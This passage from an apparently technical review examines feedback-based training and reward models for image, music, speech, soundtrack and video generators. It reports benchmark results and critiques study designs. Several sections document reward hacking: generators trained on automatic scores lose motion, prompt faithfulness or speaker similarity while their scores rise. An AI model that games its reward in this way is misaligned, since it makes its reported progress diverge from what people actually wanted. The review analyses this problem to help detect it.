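|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map to street photograph | Semantic layout | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Filling a hole | Closeness to the original in the hole | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sketch to face | Likeness to the right person | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The gains in hole-filling were fairly consistent. With the generator Pix2Pix, 82% of pictures improved. Likeness scores for faces rose by as much as 29.8% but stayed at about 0.13 or below, on a scale where identical faces score 1. The layout score fell for all six generators, by as much as 34.9%, even though structural similarity to the target photographs rose by 20.2% on average.

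Hassani and colleagues conclude that feedback helps where the training criterion overlaps with the property being measured. The training rewarded closeness to the target in pixels and appearance, which is nearly the same as the hole-filling score but doesn't ensure that a segmentation program can recognise a car. This is a plausible explanation of the street results, but three tasks are too few to establish it. A perfect copy of the target would score perfectly on all three, so the overlap is a matter of degree, and it isn't obvious in advance that it should be greater for a person's identity than for the layout of a street. The explanation also doesn't account for the two losses on the other tasks. A direct test would be to add the segmentation score to q and repeat the street experiment, which Hassani and colleagues leave to future work.

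They also report that the effect on street photographs changes sign when they change only the criterion for choosing among trained versions and numbers of passes. Part of the loss may therefore come from how they made that choice.

The experiment also does not control for computation. The generators with and without feedback trained on the same pictures for the same number of epochs, but those with feedback made extra passes in both training and use. Ordinary generators with the same additional computation might have gained as much, especially since all of them trained for only 15 epochs. Hassani and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the results to the method as a whole rather than to the feedback alone.

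There is little evidence that the penalty itself helps. Removing it from Pix2Pix had small, mixed effects, and the best settings for two of the three tasks already set its weight to zero.

### A critic and a trained corrector

*From Reflection to Perfection* (Zhuo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents ReflectionFlow, in which a critic describes the faults of the earlier picture in words, whereas RRFC leaves the generator to infer them. FLUX.1-dev makes a first picture, and a vision-language model writes a "reflection", a short instruction such as one to move an object or change its colour. A version of FLUX trained as a corrector then makes a new picture from the original prompt, the reflection and the flawed picture. The cycle repeats, usually in several parallel chains, and a scoring model, the verifier, picks the best result.

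To train the corrector, Zhuo and colleagues assembled a million examples, each with a flawed picture, a better one and a reflection explaining how to get from one to the other. The pairs come from four sources, each with its own idea of "better":

- For prompts that list objects, colours and positions, FLUX made ten pictures, and a detection program checked them. The highest-scoring pictures became the better ones and the lowest-scoring the flawed ones.
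- For general prompts, HPSv2, CLIP and PickScore together ranked ten pictures, and the researchers paired some from the top with some from the bottom.
- A language model shortened detailed prompts. The picture from the detailed prompt counted as better, subject to a check by reward models.
- In existing editing data, the edited picture counted as better and the source as flawed.

The corrector therefore learns to increase a mixture of faithfulness, predicted preference and detail. The editing pairs mainly teach it to follow instructions, since the source picture's only fault may be that it doesn't match the edited picture's caption.

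Zhuo and colleagues compared ReflectionFlow with simpler ways of using 32 pictures per prompt. The table gives GenEval scores, including scores for two of its categories.

| Method | GenEval | Position | Colours on the right objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Best of 32 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 32 pictures with rewritten prompts | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ReflectionFlow, 32 pictures | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

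Selection alone accounts for three quarters of the total gain, and the corrector's reflections add 0.04 to the score from prompt rewriting. Revision helps most with positioning objects, which even the best of 32 pictures often gets wrong. Best-of-32 selection is still better than revision at putting colours on the right objects.

These results also depend on the verifier, which other researchers had designed for GenEval. With GPT-4o as the verifier and 16 pictures per prompt, a single chain of 16 rounds scored 0.78, and 16 parallel chains of one round scored 0.74. Adding rounds helped more than adding chains, but both scores were below the 0.85 achieved by plain selection from 32 pictures with the specialised verifier.

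### Regenerating instead of editing

In *Refinement via Regeneration*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that revising a picture by editing it preserves too much of the original. An editing instruction may mention only some of the faults, and an editor tends to preserve everything the instruction doesn't mention. In one example, the prompt asks for a bed to the right of a frisbee, but the first picture shows the frisbee on the bed and a window filling over half of the scene. Two editing systems kept the window, which left too little room to rearrange the objects.

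Guo and colleagues use BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. BAGEL normally edits with two encodings of the source picture, one of its content and one of its pixels. They discard the pixel encoding and the editing instruction. The model receives the user's prompt and the content encoding of the first picture, then generates a new picture from noise. It can still reuse parts of the first picture that suit the prompt, such as the grass under a dog, but it doesn't have to.

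A picture counts as better if it is more faithful to the prompt. A language model wrote the training prompts, BAGEL and GPT-4o generated pictures for them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which pictures matched their prompts. Each of the 100,000 training examples pairs a mismatched picture with a matching one for the same prompt. The pictures were generated independently, so the better one is not an edited copy of the worse one.

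Regeneration raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best editing method. On UniGenBench++, another test of faithfulness, it raised the score from 61.53 to 77.41, compared with 69.86 for the best editing method. The large gain on UniGenBench++ may partly reflect the training data, because Guo and colleagues took their prompt categories from that benchmark.

A set of comparisons on a third benchmark, DPGBench, helps to separate the causes.

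| Version of BAGEL | DPGBench |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.02 |
| Trained only on the matching pictures | 84.62 |
| Regeneration, first picture only | 84.08 |
| Regeneration with editing data added | 85.70 |
| Regeneration with the pixel encoding restored | 86.41 |
| Regeneration | 87.21 |

Good pictures alone produced little improvement, and the trained model's first attempts were no better than the original's, so the gain comes from the second pass. This is stronger evidence than RRFC offers. But restoring the pixel encoding preserved three quarters of the gain, so the freedom to change pixels seems to matter less than the overall argument suggests. The second pass also doubles the number of pictures generated, and a comparison with the better of two independent pictures would show how much of the gain comes from generating a second picture.

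All three benchmarks measure how well the picture matches the prompt, so they would not detect the loss of something the user liked. If the shopkeeper likes the light and the glaze in the second mug picture and wants only the vase removed, an editor that removes it gives her what she wants, while regenerating the picture may remove the vase but also change the mug and the light.

### Revision against the best of many

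Several of these comparisons leave open whether revision is a better use of computation than generating more images. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, January 2026) tests this without training any model. A vision-language model acts as critic and is given the prompt, the latest image and a verifier's answers to questions about that image. It can continue editing, go back to the previous image, start again or stop. The paper compares this method with parallel sampling, which is best-of-n with the same number of images and the same verifier.

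The prompts came from ConceptMix, a benchmark that combines up to seven objects, colours, shapes, styles and relations in a prompt. A prompt counts as solved only if the picture gets all of them right. For the human study, 75 people compared pictures that Qwen-Image had made for 150 of the harder prompts. Three people judged each pair, and the order was random. Both methods were allowed the same number of steps, which the paper gives as 16 in one place and 8 in another.

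| Concepts in the prompt | Solved, best of parallel pictures | Solved, revision | People preferring the revised picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.1% | 79.6% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 51.2% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| 7 | 49.6% | 64.3% | 54.7% |

Overall, people preferred the revised picture 58.7% of the time. The figure for six concepts is uncertain, because a table in the same paper gives 64.7% for the revised picture and 47.3% for the other method, which add up to more than 100%. The preference also doesn't grow steadily with the number of concepts. At seven concepts, people preferred the revised picture 54.7% of the time, but with 165 judgements the sampling error is about 4 percentage points even if raters judged independently, so the result is compatible with no preference.

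The 58.7% preference for revised pictures is consistent with the larger gains in solved prompts. If people always chose a solved picture over an unsolved one and otherwise chose at random, the revised picture would win 50% plus half the difference in solve rates. That is about 60%, 58% and 57% for five, six and seven concepts, and the average is close to the observed figure. People therefore seem to value the corrections, and there is little sign that revision made the pictures more or less attractive in other ways.

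The study's design made such a result more likely, though. Before choosing, participants answered yes-or-no questions about every concept in the prompt, so they had just checked each picture for mistakes. People who only glanced at the two pictures might have cared less about a missing object.

### Damage to what was already right

A revision that corrects one fault can introduce another. In one of Jaiswal and colleagues' examples, the prompt was for a lively flamingo dancing in a rainforest. The critic's instruction to make the bird more "animated" led the editor to produce something like a cartoon. The critic then went back to the previous picture and specified spread wings instead. Removing the options to go back or start again lowered the share of solved prompts only from 69.7% to 67.3%, so these options account for a small part of the benefit. They also depend on the critic detecting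 the damage, and Jaiswal and colleagues found that the critic sometimes mistakenly called for changes to pictures that were already correct.

A single chain of revisions scored 80.5 on another benchmark's basic prompts about relations between objects, compared with 88.3 for parallel sampling. Revision may have spoiled correct arrangements, or independent samples may have provided more chances to produce a correct one. Running chains of revisions in parallel raised the score to 88.1.

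Guo and colleagues ran a second round of their method on pictures that were already correct. In the three examples they show, the second round kept the correct content, and it changed a bench with one armrest into a more natural bench with none. Three examples are too few to tell how often a second round does harm. In Hassani and colleagues' experiment, average quality on the favourable tasks rose over the first few passes and then stayed level up to the tenth.

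The average share of correct details can stay level while revisions continue to spoil some of them. Suppose that each pass repairs 50% of the wrong details and spoils 5% of the right ones. If 70% of details are right at first, 81.5% are right after one pass, and the share eventually settles at about 91%. From then on, every pass spoils about 4.5% of all details and repairs the same number, so individual users may still see a correct detail disappear. To detect this, researchers would have to count the details that change from right to wrong.

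ReflectionFlow uses its verifier to keep the best picture so far, which protects against revisions that make the picture worse. In *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o inspects each picture and rewrites the prompt, and the generator starts afresh from the new wording. After three rounds the system returns the last picture, even if an earlier one was better. Two people judged the results for 200 prompts and found only marginal gains from further rounds.

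Rewriting can also change the request, as it did with *POET*'s city skyline. One of Khan and colleagues' prompts is for an oil painting of a couple in evening dress, caught in heavy rain with no umbrellas. Removing the umbrella took three rounds. In the process, the rewriter added a vintage car and reflections on the wet ground to the prompt, and its last version included an instruction to make the car more prominent. The final picture has no umbrella, but the user never requested the car, just as the flowers beside the mug were never requested.

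### Turning reflection into training

Critics' judgements can serve as training data. For ReflectionFlow, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 annotated pairs of pictures by listing the differences, choosing the better picture, and then writing the reflection. Zhuo and colleagues kept the choices that agreed with the pair's original label and used them as preference pairs to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then used this model to remove poor examples from the million in the dataset and, in some experiments, to select finished pictures.

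No person voted on these pairs, so the reward model learns the preferences of other models. Requiring the labels to agree also removes some of the most informative pairs. Suppose HPSv2 and PickScore score the mug with flowers higher, but GPT-4o chooses the dull mug because of the words "nothing else". The two labels disagree, so the pair is left out of the training data, and the reward model can't learn from it that those words should outweigh the flowers.

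*Step Back to Move Forward* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "reflection" to mean something quite different. At one randomly chosen step of generation, the program removes some noise under strong text guidance, reverses the step under weak guidance, and then continues under strong guidance. Because the predictions under strong and weak guidance differ, the reversal produces a noisy picture that is shifted from the original in the direction of the stronger guidance. The method uses no critic and forms no preference pairs.

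The program does this for half of the pictures in each group, scores all the finished pictures and computes their advantages as in Flow-GRPO. It then adds a loss for the reflected pictures,

max(A, 0) × ½ ‖v_θ − v_target‖²,

where A is the picture's advantage, v_θ is the generator's predicted velocity just before the reflection, and v_target is the velocity that would have led straight to the corrected state. The generator thus learns to reach good corrected states directly. Users get a single ordinary pass, with no revision and no additional waiting time.

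Wu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 in this way and compared it with DanceGRPO, which they trained for 5% more steps to offset the extra computation that reflection requires. Their method scored higher on HPSv2.1 and on four held-out scores. Compared with the untrained FLUX, though, PickScore stayed at 0.230 and the CLIP score fell from 0.388 to 0.369. In a blind comparison on 360 samples, people preferred its images to DanceGRPO's 73% of the time for match to the text, 69% for image quality and 68% for aesthetics. This is good evidence that the method does less damage than DanceGRPO, but the blind comparison did not include the untrained generator.

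Replacing the correction with random noise removed most of the benefit, so the correction's direction matters. Since that direction comes from stronger guidance, the generator may partly be learning to behave as if the guidance were higher. Comparing the trained generator with the original FLUX at several guidance levels would show how much of the gain a developer could get by changing the guidance setting alone.

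## Experiments with audio and video

A rater can see two pictures at once, but has to listen to two songs in turn and compare the second with a memory of the first. Judging a pair of 20-second clips takes at least 40 seconds, and a rater who stops early may miss the part that matters. Faults can also be brief. In a five-second video, a hand might pass through the handle of a mug for a fifth of a second. If a reward model is given two frames per second, there is only a 40% chance that those frames include the fault.

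In video, faithfulness to the prompt also depends on timing. If the prompt is "a hand lifts a white mug from a table", every frame can show a hand, a mug and a table even though the mug never leaves the table. If a reward model scores each frame separately and averages the results, shuffling the frames doesn't change the score, and repeating the best frame for the whole clip can raise it. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, names motion and coherence over long stretches as reasons why rewards are much harder to design for video than for images.

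### Music and the taste of its listeners

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a music generator on human feedback. They started from MusicLM, a Google model that builds its output piece by piece, as Janus-Pro does. They used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to raise three rewards.

The first reward measures how well the music matches the prompt, using a network called MuLan that compares text with music much as CLIP compares text with pictures. MuLan learned from 10-second clips, so the program scores three parts of each 30-second piece and averages them. A piece that changed key and tempo every ten seconds could therefore still score well. The second reward comes from a network that predicts how people would rate a clip's sound quality, from 1 to 5, if they ignored the music itself.

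The third reward comes from users' votes. Visitors to a Google website typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them, with no instructions on what to listen for. Cideron and colleagues kept only the votes of people who had listened to both clips and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the remaining 300,000 pairs.

The MusicRL generator has three versions. MusicRL-R learned from text match and sound quality, MusicRL-U learned from the votes, and MusicRL-RU learned from text match and sound quality first and then from the votes. Three experienced listeners rated clips from each pair of generators for 101 prompts. The win rates exclude ties.

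| Comparison | Win rate of the first generator |
|---|---|
| MusicRL-R against MusicLM | 83% |
| MusicRL-U against MusicLM | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicLM | 87% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicRL-R | 66% |
| MusicRL-RU against MusicRL-U | 62% |

Leaving out ties makes the leads look larger. MusicRL-R won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%, so counting each tie as half a win gives 76%. Still, listeners clearly preferred all three trained versions to the original, and the votes added information that the other two rewards lacked.

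MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U both received an average rating of 3.54 out of 5, although only MusicRL-U was trained on users' votes. The rating instructions may have helped MusicRL-R, because they asked listeners to consider text match and sound quality as well as overall appeal. The users who voted had no such instructions and didn't take part in the final test. Cideron and colleagues list this difference between users and raters as a limitation.

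### What the music votes reward

The reward model predicted only 60% of the votes that Cideron and colleagues had held back. Team members who listened to 156 of the pairs also agreed with the users 60% of the time. For comparison, ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other on 65.3% of image pairs.

Cideron and colleagues tested what users were responding to by giving the reward model less information. Removing the prompt made no significant difference to its accuracy. Cutting the clips to between 3 and 5 seconds lowered accuracy from 60% to 56%, although a few seconds should be enough to hear whether a recording is clean. Users chose the clip with the higher text-match score 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time. Cideron and colleagues conclude that text match and sound quality explain only part of people's preferences, and that much of the rest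 is musicality, which takes longer to hear.

The conclusion about sound quality and musicality is plausible, but the one about text match needs a qualification. Both clips in a pair came from the same generator and the same prompt, so they probably matched the prompt about equally well. If one clip had been a waltz and the other the requested punk song, users might have chosen the punk song because it matched the prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that users are indifferent to getting what they asked for. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review, cites the study as evidence that current measures of music are inadequate, and the two low percentages support that claim.

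A reward model that ignores the prompt is risky to optimise. Training on the votes raised the predicted preference from −1.5 to over 1.5 but lowered the text-match score from 0.58 to 0.55, and text match fell drastically with further training. Over-optimisation of the vote-based reward began after fewer than 2,000 steps, whereas the other two rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise, so Cideron and colleagues trained on the votes last and only briefly. When they trained on sound quality alone, predicted user preference began to fall after 10,000 steps.

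They chose which version of each generator to test by checking these scores and listening to the music. The win rates therefore apply to versions from before the generators were over-optimised, and they don't measure how bad the over-optimised ones sounded.

### Cleaner speech in a slightly different voice

In speech enhancement, the conditioning input is a noisy recording, and the output should be the same person saying the same words without the noise. A listener who hears only the output can judge whether it sounds pleasant, but not whether the voice matches the original speaker's. The conflict between accuracy and naturalness that Blau and Michaeli described for pictures can therefore also arise in speech enhancement.

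In *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) used predicted listener ratings to train a speech enhancer. Their generator produced 32 cleaned versions of each noisy recording. UTMOS, a network that predicts listener ratings, ranked the versions without comparing them to the original speaker. The four highest-scoring versions served as winners and the four lowest as losers for direct preference optimization (DPO). In one run, they combined DPO with the generator's ordinary training objective of reproducing the clean recording.

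Speaker similarity in the table compares the output with the clean recording of the same person, and identical voices score 1.

| Training | Predicted rating, no echo | Speaker similarity, no echo | Predicted rating, echo | Speaker similarity, echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 3.91 | 0.691 | 2.03 | 0.445 |
| DPO alone | 4.21 | 0.651 | 3.18 | 0.454 |
| DPO with the ordinary objective | 4.17 | 0.667 | 2.86 | 0.477 |

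On recordings without echo, the predicted quality of the speech rose, but its similarity to the speaker's voice fell. Adding the ordinary objective recovered about 40% of the lost similarity. On recordings with echo, both measures improved, probably because the original generator did so badly on them that almost any clean-up also brought the voice closer to the speaker's. NISQA, another predicted rating, was not used in training and rose on both kinds of recording, so the generator wasn't merely exploiting quirks of UTMOS.

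Twenty volunteers then compared recordings from before and after the combined training, using 30 recordings without echo. The trained version got 378 of the 600 votes, or 63%, and won on 23 of the 30 recordings. This is good evidence that the speech became more pleasant. But the volunteers judged naturalness and listening comfort, so they had no reason to penalise a changed voice, and speaker similarity had fallen from 0.691 to 0.667 on this kind of recording. It is unclear whether people can hear a drop of that size. Li, Hou and colleagues also didn't measure whether the words stayed the same, which matters more to someone with a hearing aid than how pleasant the voice is.

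Another of their experiments used the real clean recording as the winner in each pair. This is the most faithful answer possible, but training on it only raised the predicted rating from 3.91 to 3.92. Speaker similarity also stayed nearly the same, at 0.688. They suggest that the model learns nothing from such pairs that it doesn't already learn in ordinary training. Both the gain in pleasantness and the drift away from the speaker came from training on UTMOS's ranking of the generator's own attempts.

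### Soundtracks for silent video

In *V2A-DPO*, Chan, Gang and colleagues (2026) trained soundtrack generators using a reward model called AudioScore. AudioScore uses five existing measures: the match between sound and video, the match between sound and text, the timing error in seconds, a general quality score, and a quality score for speech. A small network turns these five numbers into probabilities that a person would call the soundtrack "Good", "Medium" or "Bad". The network was trained on people's ratings of 10,000 soundtracks for 2,000 videos.

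The generator made five soundtracks for each of 50,000 videos. For each video, the soundtrack with the highest probability of "Good" became the winner of a preference pair, and the one with the highest probability of "Bad" became the loser. About 46,000 pairs remained after filtering. Chan, Gang and colleagues added 2,000 pairs labelled by people because they thought the five measures could not capture whether a soundtrack feels immersive.

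Training begins with easy pairs, in which the winner is far better than the loser. The program measures the gap as

½ [ (P_w(Good) − P_l(Good)) + (P_l(Bad) − P_w(Bad)) ],

where w is the winner and l the loser. If the winner has a 90% chance of being "Good" and 2% of being "Bad", and the loser has 10% and 70%, the gap is 0.74. Pairs above 0.7, which make up 81% of the total, come first. The human-labelled pairs all go into the second stage.

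The table shows results for two soundtrack generators, MMAudio and the smaller Frieren. It also includes versions trained with DDPO, using AudioScore's probability of "Good" as the reward.

| Generator | Distance from real soundtracks (lower is better) | Quality score | Match to video | Timing error, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAudio | 60.60 | 17.40 | 33.22 | 0.44 |
| MMAudio, DDPO | 54.81 | 18.34 | 33.89 | 0.39 |
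| MMAudio, V2A-DPO | 51.38 | 19.21 | 34.08 | 0.35 |
| Frieren | 106.10 | 12.25 | 22.78 | 0.85 |
| Frieren, DDPO | 75.41 | 13.12 | 23.19 | 0.65 |
| Frieren, V2A-DPO | 69.98 | 13.98 | 24.11 | 0.62 |

Every measure improved, but the last three are among the inputs to AudioScore, so training targeted them directly. The distance from real soundtracks is better evidence because AudioScore doesn't include it. But it compares whole batches of soundtracks statistically, so it can't show whether a particular door slam comes at the right moment.

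Sorting the pairs by difficulty contributed little. Without it, training still achieved 86% of the full improvement, reducing MMAudio's distance from real soundtracks to 52.66. The strength of the DPO penalty, β, mattered much more. With β at 1,000 instead of 600, the distance rose to 82.36 and the quality score fell to 11.15, both much worse than before training. In theory, a higher β keeps a generator closer to the original, so the penalty alone can't explain this failure, and developers can't assume that a stricter setting is safer.

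Chan, Gang and colleagues report no listening test of the trained generators. They included 2,000 human-labelled pairs to make the soundtracks more immersive, but they varied β and the sorting threshold and not these pairs, so it is unclear whether the pairs had that effect.

### Separate scores for looks, motion and text

A single vote on a video mixes even more qualities than a vote on a picture. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore had professional annotators judge which video in each pair had better visual quality, which had better motion, and which matched the prompt better, allowing ties. The dataset contains 182,000 pairs, made by 12 generators from 16,000 prompts. *SoliReward* (2025), a later reward model for video, adds physical plausibility as a criterion, including whether water and cloth move realistically.

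Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model, VideoReward, to predict all three answers. To handle ties, they extended the Bradley-Terry formula with a constant θ, which they set to 5. The probability that people prefer video A to video B becomes

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B)),

and whatever probability remains after counting wins for A and for B belongs to ties. With equal scores, each video wins one vote in six and the rest are ties. If A leads by 2 points, it wins 60% of the time, ties 38% and loses 3%. The ordinary formula often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators had called equal, and the extension reduces this.

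VideoReward computes its visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt. This keeps the prompt from influencing a judgement about sharpness, but it also means the motion score can't reflect whether the user wanted little movement. The annotators' guidelines count still scenes against motion quality, so a video of a motionless lake could lose points for motion even if the user asked for one.

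With ties excluded, VideoReward predicted 73.6% of overall preferences on a new test set of videos from recent generators. VideoScore, an older reward model, predicted 50.2%, no better than guessing, although it had predicted 71.7% on videos from earlier generators. HPSv3 also lost accuracy on newer pictures, and reward models for video may become outdated in the same way.

### Three ways to use VideoReward

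Liu, Liu and colleagues tested three methods of improving a video generator. Flow-DPO is the version of DPO for flow models described earlier. Flow-RWR continues ordinary training but multiplies each video's loss by exp(r), so a video with a reward of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. Flow-NRG leaves the generator unchanged and steers each video during generation by adjusting the velocity:

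v_new = v − w × t/(1 − t) × ∇r.

Here ∇r is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, w sets the strength, and t runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (finished video). A separate reward model, trained on noisy videos, supplies ∇r.

Deriving Flow-DPO from the version of DPO for diffusion models gives a penalty of β(1 − t)², which is very small when the video is still mostly noise (at t = 0.9, it is a hundredth of its full strength). Liu, Liu and colleagues compared this penalty with a constant β. The win rates are against the generator before Flow-DPO training.

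| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Text match | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.19 |
| Preferred videos only | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.31 |
| Flow-RWR | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, varying β | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.41 |

With the varying β, the generator improved greatly on looks and motion, but its videos matched the prompt better than the original generator's only 28% of the time. Training used the average of the three scores, so large gains on two of them could outweigh a loss on the third, and a developer who tracked only the average would have missed that loss. Leaving out some of the things the user wanted to see moving may be the easiest way to make motion smooth.

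The win rates are weaker evidence than they look, because VideoReward both relabelled the training pairs, in place of people, and picked the winners. The figures therefore measure how well each method optimised VideoReward. Scores on VBench, a separate set of automatic tests, rose by only 0.22 points with the best method. Liu, Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the generator trained with that method with the original, and report that the results confirmed the gains.

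Flow-NRG lets a user change the weights on looks, motion and text match, which shows the trade-off between them. With all the weight on text match, the win rates were 61% for looks, 46% for motion and 70% for text match. With the weight split between looks and motion, they were 86% for looks, 93% for motion and 27% for text match. With 80% of the weight on text match and 10% on each of the other two, all three win rates were between 61% and 67%.

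Liu, Liu and colleagues also warn that too much Flow-DPO training made the videos significantly worse, and that VideoReward may keep giving high scores to videos that people consider much worse. They don't give figures for either effect.

### Why a still video can score well

Later studies measured one such failure, the loss of motion. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied programs that edit videos according to instructions. If the instruction is to change the colour of a walking woman's coat, she should keep walking. They made three slowed versions of each of 120 edited videos. One kept only every second frame and held it for twice as long, another kept only every fourth frame and held it for four times as long, and the last repeated the first frame throughout. They then counted how often a reward model gave its highest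 score to a slowed version.

| Score | Slowed version ranked first |
|---|---|
| Combined score for match, preservation and consistency | 97% |
| The same without consistency | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion only | 98% |
| VideoReward, text match only | 22% |

Three of the four candidates are slowed, so random choice would pick a slowed one 75% of the time. VideoScore therefore seems mostly unable to distinguish slowed videos from the original, rather than biased towards stillness as Li, Gao and colleagues describe it. The combined score is clearly biased, because it includes a term for consistency between frames, which is highest when the frames are identical.

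The result for VideoReward's motion score is stranger, since its annotators were told to mark down still scenes. The videos they judged were probably rarely still but often had jerky or distorted movement. A reward model could learn from them that less movement means fewer faults, much as a text reward model can learn that longer answers are better. Disagreement between annotators adds to the risk, because it leads video reward models to learn superficial shortcuts, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026).

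Human raters, by contrast, strongly preferred the original. In 500 votes by 25 raters, 96% favoured it over the version with every second frame held, and 98% over the version with every fourth frame held. On these pairs and some with faked motion, the combined score agreed with the majority only 32% of the time. Yet on unaltered edits, the same score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human quality ratings, almost the highest of any score in the study. A score's agreement with people on normal outputs is evidently little assurance that it will agree with them on outputs that only optimisation would produce.

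### Optimisation that removes motion

Li, Gao and colleagues then trained an editing generator, UniVideo, on the combined score by passing the score back through the last generation step. Motion fell by 61%, while the match between video and text improved. When they selected the best of several ordinary outputs instead of training, motion didn't fall noticeably, which fits the earlier finding that selection exploits a score less than training does. The loss of motion also depends on the generator. In a test of CogVideoX-2b on only eight videos, training on the combined score increased motion by 19%, whereas training on VideoScore reduced it by 42%.

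In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in Wan2.1, a text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward model scores videos in compressed form. They kept this model fixed while training the generator on its scores, and continued some ordinary training to keep the generator from changing too much.

| Training steps | Reward | Videos with clear motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
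|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1% | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2% | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8% | 64.2 | 97.6 |

In a test set of 72 videos, the number with clear motion fell from 49 to 20 while consistency rose, so a developer tracking consistency would have seen an improvement. A second table in the paper gives quite different values for a fixed reward at step 500, with 67.1% of videos moving and image quality at 60.0. The exact course of the decline is uncertain, but image quality fell in both tables. Without the ordinary training, the videos began to blur after about 15 steps and collapsed by step 100.

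A reward for still images can have the same effect. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) describes training a video generator with ImageReward, which judges one frame at a time. Applying it to randomly chosen frames instead of only the last one lowered a measure of motion by more than 10 percentage points. The paper attributes this drop to ImageReward responding to texture and text match while having no information about what happens between frames.

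Optimisation can reduce or increase motion, depending on what the score rewards. *Reward Forcing* (2025), a different project with nearly the same name, gave more weight to high-reward videos during training to make motion livelier.

### Teaching the score to see motion

Li, Gao and colleagues tried to fix the reward model. They gave it the differences between successive frames as an extra input and trained it to rank original videos above slowed ones. A reward model trained only on these pairs might learn that more movement is always better, so they also included losing examples in which every frame shifts and rotates at random. They also kept its scores on ordinary videos close to those of the original reward model.

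The repaired model never ranked a slowed version first, and training UniVideo on it changed motion by only 1%. Removing any part of the repair made the model worse. Without the frame differences, it detected mild slowing only 47% of the time. Without the shaking examples, it rejected shaky videos only 53% of the time, and without the tie to the original scores, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.40. Raters judged the slowed clips but not the videos from the trained generators, so it is still untested whether people would prefer those videos.

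During training, CoRe updates the reward model after each change to the generator, using the generator's latest videos and real videos of high and low quality. The generator only has to match the score of a real video for the same prompt and gains nothing by exceeding it. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier, related method for a larger generator, which periodically retrains the reward model on new human votes as the generator changes.

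With CoRe, the share of videos with clear motion rose from 68.1% to 86.7%, and the total VBench score rose from 83.96 to 84.92. But image quality fell to 64.4, about as low as with the fixed reward after 1,000 steps, and the subject became less consistent. Su, Han and colleagues attribute the lower consistency to the added motion. All these scores are automatic, and the motion score doesn't measure whether the prompts called for more motion. Someone who asks for a mug standing on a table, for example, may not want the camera to circle it.

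### Evidence of reward hacking in each medium

Reward hacking is best documented in images, where people have judged both what training improved and what it damaged, including the loss of variety. For video, programs measured how much motion the trained generators lost, but people judged different clips, which researchers had slowed by hand. Those clips had the same frames as the originals, so only the motion differed. A trained generator's videos may also be sharper or closer to the prompt, and some users might accept less motion in return.

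These audio experiments provide even less evidence, only a falling text-match score in MusicRL and a small loss of speaker similarity in speech enhancement. No listener compared an over-optimised version with an earlier one. This lack of evidence doesn't mean audio generators are safer to train, because similar damage in music would be harder to notice. A program can measure movement or colour saturation in seconds, but there is no comparable measure of whether a melody develops. MusicRL's vote-based reward was over-optimised within 2,000 steps, and its developers decided when to stop partly by listening. Playing listeners music generated from the same prompt at several stages of that training, and asking separately about appeal and match to the prompt, would show what was lost and when.

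## Blind votes by users and reports on production models

In most of the training experiments so far, people judged outputs they had not asked for. Public leaderboards, such as Arena Intelligence's, come closer to ordinary use because visitors cast blind votes on pictures made from their own prompts. The site converts these votes into a rating for each generator. Ban and colleagues trained two generators partly on the site's past votes, then entered them on the site to collect new votes.

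### Three rewards and a gate

The training combined three rewards: the score from the preference model built on about 5 million votes, the share of faithfulness questions that a picture passes, and the share of questions about unwanted additions that it passes. For a strict prompt, the questions about additions cover the background, the style and anything the user ruled out, and the final one is whether the picture is free of prominent things that nobody requested. One strict prompt was for a round logo with "no background", so its questions covered whether the background was plain and whether the logo had turned into a photograph.

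The third reward counts only for prompts automatically labeled as strict, and the labeling missed 22 of the 122 test prompts that the researchers considered strict. When a strict prompt is missed, a vase beside the mug would not be penalized.

The three rewards have different scales, so the program converts each into standard deviations above or below the current batch's average, z = (r − μ)/σ, and adds the results with equal weights. If adding the vase raises a picture's preference score by one standard deviation and lowers its score for unwanted additions by one, the total reward stays the same.

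The total then goes into DiffusionNFT, which uses each picture's reward to pull the generator towards that picture or push it away. Ban and colleagues subtract the average reward of the pictures made for the same prompt, but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Three nearly identical mugs therefore keep nearly identical rewards, whereas Flow-GRPO's formula would exaggerate the tiny differences between them.

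### The veto

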